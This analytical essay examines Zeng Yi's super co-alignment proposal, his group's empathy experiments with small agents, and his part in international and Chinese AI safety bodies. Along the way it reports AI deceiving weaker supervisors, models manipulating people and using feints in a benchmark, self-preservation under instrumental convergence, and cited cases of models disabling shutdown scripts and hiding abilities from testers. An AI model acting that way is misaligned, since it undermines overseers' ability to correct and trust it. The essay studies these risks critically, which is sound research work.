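Zeng and colleagues first argue that present methods would fail. Training on human ratings would stop working once a system far exceeded human understanding, because raters could no longer reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Another method uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In an experiment the paper cites, supervision by a GPT-2-level model drew out much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model could deceive its weaker supervisor undetected. They add that success with GPT-4 may not carry over to a superintelligence, which might have no motive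 to keep learning from a weaker supervisor.

These are good reasons to doubt that either method is enough. But the paper's claim that existing approaches rely "solely on human feedback and set guidelines" is too strong. Some of the methods it lists replace most human ratings with ratings by another AI. In others, called assistance games, the AI is unsure what people want and has to find out by cooperating with them, which is close to what Zeng wants.

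Their own plan has an external and an "intrinsic" part. External oversight would use automated tests to assess a system's values on many dimensions. Interpretability tools, which relate a model's behaviour to its internal workings, would find each case of misalignment and its cause so that people or the system could correct it. Safeguards would change as AI developed, and humans would keep the final decision. The automated checking is a weak point because people would depend on software to judge a superintelligence, and the paper does not say how they would know the software was right.

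Intrinsic alignment would start with a sense of self. The AI would perceive its own body, build up experience, and learn what it can do and what harm its actions cause. It would then use that experience to model other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind, and to feel another's distress as if it were its own. Zeng and colleagues expect this to lead to moral intuition, then moral reasoning, and finally helping others without being told to. They want developers to begin while AI is still controllable, and compare the process to teaching a child.

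Their main argument is an analogy with mammals, whose care for offspring gradually widened to mates, kin and groups. A superintelligence would not have this evolutionary history, so its designers would have to supply whatever made mammals care.

The paper also draws on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Chinese philosopher who summed up his ethics in four sentences. Zeng and colleagues apply three of them to AI. Before training, a model has neither good nor evil, and training on human data gives it both. Developers then rate its answers to teach it to know good from evil. Zeng and colleagues think this last step fails, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" for the link between thinking and a self.

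Wang's sentences describe the stages of training neatly but do not show that a machine needs a self. Wang held that people know good from evil innately, while a machine would have to get this knowledge from its designers. Descartes argued that whoever thinks must exist, not that a thinker must first have a sense of self. Wang's fourth sentence, about doing good and removing evil, is closer to the practical problem, because a system could know what people call good and still not do it.

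### Experiments on empathy

Zeng's group has tried parts of the intrinsic approach on very small agents. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) bases its task on the story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. The agent moves around a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 per step. It gets no points for saving people or leaving vats intact.

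Its concern for others comes from imagined rewards. The program invents many random reward schemes and estimates, from the agent's own moves, how much it could still earn under each scheme from any position. An agent that enters a vat stays stuck, so it can learn from experience what being trapped costs. To judge an action, it puts the other person's position into the same estimates and compares the result with doing nothing. It estimates damage to its surroundings from its own position, counting only losses. The total reward is

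(task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

where α and β set the weight of damage and empathy.

In the four layouts with a trapped person, this agent rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time. In one of them it took a longer route so that its blow would not also break an empty vat. DQN, a standard learning method that used only the task reward, rescued the person at most 3.5% of the time in three of the layouts. In the fourth it did so 98.7% of the time, because the vat stood in its way. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, did poorly when a rescue required a detour. In one layout without a trapped person, the new agent left only 66.6% of the empty vats standing on average, although the paper says it learned to go around them.

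*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns to share another agent's distress. The agent first encounters danger itself and turns from green to red. Its distress neurons and the neurons that perceive red fire close together in time, which strengthens the connections between them. When the agent later sees another agent turn red, its own distress neurons fire and lower a signal modelled on dopamine. The signal recovers when the other agent is safe, and this recovery acts as a reward.

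The agent earned 10 points for achieving its own goal and lost 1 per step, so a detour to help lowered its score. The researchers varied its empathy by changing how strongly its distress neurons fired. At 95% it helped in every episode, at 70% in five to nine out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. They call this behaviour spontaneous, but they had weighted the empathy reward so that helping would come first. The agent began to help once that reward made up more than 47.3% of the total.

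Zeng's group also put three agents in a game with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that clears it. The empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts, compared with 6.71 for agents trained on shared rewards, 6.2 for agents that dislike inequality, 4.59 for Empathy DQN and 4.28 for the self-interested DQN. An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points, so the sacrifice is modest. With empathy set to zero, the group's network cleared 0.29 drifts, far fewer than DQN, so the methods must differ in more than empathy.

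These agents are far smaller and simpler than frontier models. The empathy network has about 16,000 parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese language model, has 235 billion, roughly 15 million times as many. The agents also have little to interpret, because they can identify who needs help from a colour or a position on the grid. In a demonstration with two robots, one called out "Stop it!" when a person bent the other's arm, but the researchers had sent it the other robot's joint signals directly.

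Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the agent to understand human morality. The co-alignment paper nevertheless overstates the results of both studies by presenting them as early demonstrations of moral intuition and reasoning.

### Understanding people in order to deceive them

Zeng describes theory of mind as a step toward morality, but skilled deception also requires it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could use its understanding of people to manipulate them and escape oversight, and they cite a study in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents.

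*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Zeng's group, tested 22 large models for such behaviour in scenarios that invited deceptive tactics. Every model used feints in at least 75% of the relevant cases, and 15 used psychological manipulation in all the cases relevant to it. Because the scenarios encouraged these tactics and another language model judged the answers, the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The results do suggest that most large models can manipulate people when a situation encourages it.

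The co-alignment paper proposes combining empathy with fixed constraints and real-time human oversight. Empathy could help because a swindler understands a victim's feelings without sharing them, whereas an AI that shared them would have a reason not to cheat. But people would need to know whether an AI shared their feelings or only understood them. In one vat layout, DQN rescued the trapped person almost as reliably as the empathic agent did, although it was only clearing its path. A capable deceptive AI could deliberately give the same impression of empathy. Interpretability tools might expose the deception, but the paper predicts that superintelligence will exceed effective human oversight.

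Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an empathic agent could be deceived by another agent that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent gave real help 124 times, fell for 63 false alarms and reached its own goal only four times. When it also checked whether the other agent was in danger, it fell for no false alarms and reached its goal in every trial. They admit that the deception was easy to detect. The check protects a kind machine from exploitation, but it does not help people tell whether a machine is kind.

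The authors' best reply is that if developers build in empathy while AI is still weak, they can test it before deception becomes a serious danger. But in the same paper they see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and they do not explain why empathy would last when those values did not. They concede that harmony is not guaranteed, and claim only that superintelligence would have good reasons to live in harmony with people if both sides managed to agree on common values.

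### Whether a self brings self-interest

Zeng and his co-authors expect a superintelligence to want things for itself, including privacy, dignity and the right to exist. *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) includes "self-preserving" in its definition of a self, so any AI with such a self has something to defend. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), led from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, treats an AI's ability to think about itself as a source of risk to human control, while Zeng sees that ability as the root of morality.

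The group's own experiments suggest that having a self is not enough to make an agent kind. Agents that could feel distress but had little empathy pursued only their own goals. In the snowdrift game, agents with 75% empathy cleared less snow when their partner was fully empathic, so a kind agent may end up doing other agents' work. Zhao and colleagues also note that human empathy can favour relatives and members of one's own group, and for a superintelligence that group might be other AIs.

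Building AI without a self might not prevent self-preservation, however. Inoue (2026) restates the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that very advanced AI will try to preserve itself whatever its main goal, because it cannot pursue any goal once people switch it off. If the theory is right, Zeng can argue that AI will need empathy whether or not it has a self, but this argument does not support giving AI a self.

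Some large models already act generously although nobody has built a self into them. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that DeepSeek models consistently pursued the collective good, even to their own disadvantage. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the models that used manipulation in every case in the 2026 benchmark, so a model's generosity in one test is poor evidence that it will be honest in another.

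The authors respond to the worry about self-interest by arguing that an empathic AI would care about others' interests as its own, and that external rules would put humans first in hard conflicts. They do not say how people could enforce those rules on a superintelligence that disagreed.

### Judging AI while human values change

Co-alignment also requires humans to change their values. This is reasonable up to a point, since an AI that held people to the values of 1800 would have defended slavery. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that releasing an AI changes the world it learned from, so training it as if the world were fixed prepares it badly for cooperation. This supports building AI that adapts to people, but it does not require people to adopt values that AI has helped to shape.

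If humans and AI can both change their values, agreement between them no longer shows that the AI is good. A persuasive superintelligence could reach agreement by changing people's minds, and it would pass a test that measured only agreement. Zeng and colleagues partly address this problem: they want humans to make the ultimate decisions, and they describe human safety as an inviolable red line. However, they also want AI to reconstruct its own safety boundaries as values evolve. They don't say which boundaries it must leave alone, and they offer no test for telling moral progress from successful manipulation.

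Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, takes the opposing view that AI should stay subordinate to people. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he thinks telling models during training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. He was criticising Anthropic's approach to its models, not responding to Zeng.

Suleyman and Zeng agree more about today's AI than about what to build next. Suleyman argues AI systems are not conscious, and Zeng says there is no "I" in a chatbot. But Zeng wants developers to start giving AI a self now, while they can still control it. If Suleyman is right, giving AI a self could shorten the period of control that Zeng's plan depends on. Suleyman's approach is also easier to reverse, because developers could later give a subordinate AI a self, but they might be unable to take one away from an AI that defends its own existence.

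## International cooperation and safety institutions

Zeng thinks no country can foresee or contain the risks of AI alone, and he wants the United Nations to be the main channel for dealing with them. He made this argument in September 2024 at a seminar of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, a text from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, contains the argument.

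### The case for the United Nations

Zeng's strongest reason for international cooperation is that AI systems are interconnected, so one government cannot keep them safe alone. A government has little control over software that people run abroad. He also said that countries with more advanced AI record more incidents, and that no country has built AI that is absolutely safe. Those two points show that every country has a safety problem, but a country might still be able to solve its own without cooperating.

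In the same speech he criticised "small yard and high fence", the American phrase for tight export controls on a few sensitive technologies. The Beijing AI Principles had opposed a "malicious AI race" without naming anyone, but here Zeng objected to a recognisable American policy.

Zeng explained his choice of the UN in a November 2025 lecture, which Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* summarises. He called the UN the only legitimate institution that represents all countries fairly, though he admitted it is inefficient and short of resources. He wanted the UN to coordinate the work of governments and groups such as the G7, not to replace that work.

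In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed Zeng to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office at the UN. The group did not propose an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though it thought governments might need one if the risks grew. Because so many people contributed to the report, it is hard to tell which ideas were Zeng's.

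By late 2025, the UN General Assembly had voted to create both the panel and the dialogue, and the Secretary-General had reported on voluntary funding options for helping countries build AI capacity. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list these steps in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. The dialogue was due to meet in July 2026, almost three years after the experts' appointment, which is slow given Zeng's view that AI risks can become real within weeks.

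The UN also has few ties to the companies that build the most advanced AI, because its members are governments. Zeng's report has a similar gap, since its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have involved developers more directly than the UN's new bodies have. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including China's Zhipu AI promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), reports that 17 Chinese companies later signed a domestic version. These promises came before the UN bodies were created, but they are voluntary.

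Zeng could point out that a company doesn't need a seat at the UN if its own government can bind it. That approach, however, depends on whether the United States and China agree. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who shares Zeng's concern about extreme risks, gave this as one reason why global efforts had been "fragmented". In *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by his institute, I-AIIG, he also blamed uncertainty about the risks and the fact that governance moves more slowly than technology.

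By November 2025 Zeng was saying that global AI governance was at risk of failure. He suggested that countries agree on specific solutions, such as compatible technical standards for privacy, instead of a single model of governance. Such agreements are easier to reach, but privacy standards would not by themselves give countries a way to stop a dangerous superintelligence.

### Expert dialogues and red lines

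Scientists have agreed on more specific limits on AI than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers, mainly from China and the West. The first statement, from October 2023, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines. The last rule supports the others, because tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable if a model can hide those abilities.

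According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Venice statement of September 2024 asked developers to show their national authorities that they were not crossing red lines. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Zeng does. The statement also called for emergency agreements between those authorities and funding for independent research on safety and verification.

It is less clear which of these statements Zeng signed. The newsletter mentions representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Venice but doesn't name them, and the academy is far larger than Zeng's institute. Singer and colleagues credit Xue with signing two of the three statements, but in their profile of Zeng, the only signature they mention is on the 2023 extinction statement.

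Zeng signed the Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, in which 21 experts called for global scientific cooperation on AI and for attention to both present harms and future risks. He also sat on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. A separate team wrote up the findings, so his advisory role does not make him responsible for them.

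In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched AIR Net, a research network on AI development and governance, according to the Liu Chao Lab (2025) at Beijing Normal University.

### Zeng's research bodies in Beijing

Zeng is the founding director of CLAI, which was active by April 2023. CLAI has published surveys, the symbiosis principles and a ranking of countries' AI governance.

Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has closer ties to government. Several city bureaus set it up on 3 September 2024, with Zeng as its head. His deputy was Wei Kai of CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to the Liu Chao Lab, and its partners include universities and companies such as the AI security firm RealAI.

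Its early plans included a system for evaluating AI ethics and safety and a "Safe AI Foundation Model". In October 2024 it published *Jailbreak Antidote* with CLAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presenting a method that adjusts a small part of a language model's internal state while the model runs, to balance safety against usefulness. Its research aims also include super co-alignment, which Zeng also pursues through a related city laboratory, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. CASIA leads this laboratory, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

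It is less clear who funds CLAI and Beijing-AISI than who leads them. A national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the 2025 country ranking, which CLAI and Beijing-AISI produced with two other bodies that Zeng directs. Those public grants supported a single project and do not show who pays the running costs of CLAI or Beijing-AISI.

### From Zeng's network to CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023. China had no official counterpart when Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on 19 June 2024 and called it "complementary" to such institutes.

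Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, doubted that this network was an important centre of activity. Its homepage had no Chinese version and linked only to work its members had already done. They recommended other Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes, though they thought Beijing-AISI, then only weeks old, might become one.

In September 2024, soon after Beijing-AISI opened, Zeng gave a speech at the UN with a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name is a direct translation of the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared five months later. Zeng may have known of the national plan early, or he may have hoped that his own network would become the national one. Several groups in Beijing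 and Shanghai seemed to be competing for that role at the time.

CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some sources wrongly date the launch to June 2025, possibly because the Carnegie study came out that month. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the eight existing institutions that the association brought together, which include Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and CASIA, but not Beijing-AISI. Zeng's institutional link is therefore through his professorship at CASIA. Singer and colleagues count him among those who helped build the association, but they put Tsinghua at its centre.

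| Body | Start | Leadership | Link to government | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAI | Active by April 2023 | Zeng, founding director | Public grants for the 2025 country ranking | Surveys, principles and rankings |
| Chinese AI Safety Network | June 2024 | Apparently founded by Zeng | None stated on its website | Links to members' work |
| Beijing-AISI | September 2024 | Zeng, founding dean | City bureaus founded it, and one supervises it | Research and tests of AI models |
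| CnAISDA | February 2025 | No director named at launch; contact address at Tsinghua | Government backing, but an unclear formal relationship | Representing China abroad |

Beijing-AISI is a city research institute that can run its own experiments, while CnAISDA is a national coalition that foreign governments can talk to. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget in mid-2025. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from China's main planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA.

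The association may already be losing its role. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected it to become China's main channel for international work on AI safety. Zeng would then have less direct access to China's AI diplomacy, unless the new organisation gives him a place.

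### Ranking countries with the AGILE Index

Zeng's organizations produce the AGILE Index, which ranks countries on AI governance. The first edition, released in February 2024, compared 14 countries on 39 indicators. It was based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development" (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*). The next edition covered 40 countries and 43 indicators (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*).

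The indicators fall into four groups: how developed a country's AI is, the conditions for governing it, the government's rules and institutions, and how well governance works. In 2025 China came first and the United States second, the reverse of the previous edition. Both scored above 60, as did Germany. All 40 countries had a national AI strategy, and 26 had passed or were drafting a general law on AI. Only 14.7% of the papers on AI governance had co-authors from more than one of the 40 countries, which suggests that scientific cooperation is still limited.

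The team attributes America's fall mainly to looser policy, especially the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe AI. It credits China with more consistent policies. Yet the index describes both countries as still drafting comprehensive AI laws.

Readers have reason to distrust a Chinese ranking that puts China first, as they would an American institute's ranking that put the United States first. Chinese public bodies funded the index, and Zeng directs all four institutes that produced it. He also belongs to the committee that issued China's national AI principles in 2019, and governments score higher on the index if they have issued such principles.

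There is little sign that the team chose the answer it wanted. The first edition put the United States ahead, and the 2025 edition places China towards the lower end for general readiness to govern. Much of the data comes from sources outside China, including Stanford University, the World Bank and the polling company Ipsos, so other researchers can check it.

The choice of indicators is a bigger problem than the authors' nationality. Research papers, patents and data centres raise a country's score, although none of them is governance. Many of the items on rules measure only whether a strategy, a set of principles or an assessment scheme exists. A country can therefore score well even if it seldom enforces its rules or has none that restrain the state's own use of AI.

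Two other measures may favour countries where criticism is difficult. The index lowers a country's score for reported AI incidents, but journalists and campaigners can report more incidents where they are free to investigate. It also counts public trust in AI as a sign of effective governance, although people may trust a system because they have heard little about its failures. The ranking is credible evidence that China has been active in AI research and rule-making, but it does little to show that China controls AI better than other countries. Outside researchers could test how much the ranking depends on these choices by leaving out the development scores and checking whether governments enforce their rules.

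### Influence on Chinese policy

CnAISDA offers little evidence that Zeng has changed policy in China. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. They thought its experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably supported it mostly to take part in international discussions.

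In Beijing-AISI's February 2026 benchmark, Tong and colleagues tested Chinese models from DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen alongside American ones. Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families level or close behind, so the institute was willing to publish a result that put an American company first. Most models handled ordinary harmful requests well but did worse on autonomous action, scientific misuse and catastrophic risks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the standard model on several measures. The researchers took this as evidence that better reasoning can make a model less safe, though a comparison of two models cannot establish a general rule.

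These tests give companies and officials useful information, but a poor score does not keep a model off the market. The power to do that belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Elmgren and Guest explain that companies must test generative AI services and submit them to the regulator before release. Zeng would have much more influence if the regulator used his institute's tests in those decisions, but there is no evidence that it does.

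Senator Bernie Sanders convened an event at the US Capitol on 30 April 2026, where Zeng spoke on existential risk alongside Xue and two researchers from North American universities. The invitation shows that Zeng can reach American politicians when relations between the two countries are poor, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders follow his advice.

China's official documents have moved closer to some of Zeng's concerns. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by TC260, a national standards committee, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might escape human prediction and control. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real outside systems. But it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", whereas Zeng calls for slower development with safety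 first.

The committee prepared the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. No source names Zeng as a contributor. The first version had already mentioned the possibility of uncontrollable AI in September 2024, days after Beijing-AISI opened, so the idea is very unlikely to have come from the institute's work.

Such warnings do not always become rules. In February 2024 the same standards committee encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but the first draft of a later, more authoritative national standard left that passage out.

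The clearest link between Zeng and national policy on loss of control dates from 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee, of which he was a member, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The 2026 framework uses almost the same words. But Xue chaired that committee, and the phrase would appeal to any government that wanted firm control over the technology, so the similarity is weak evidence of Zeng's personal influence.
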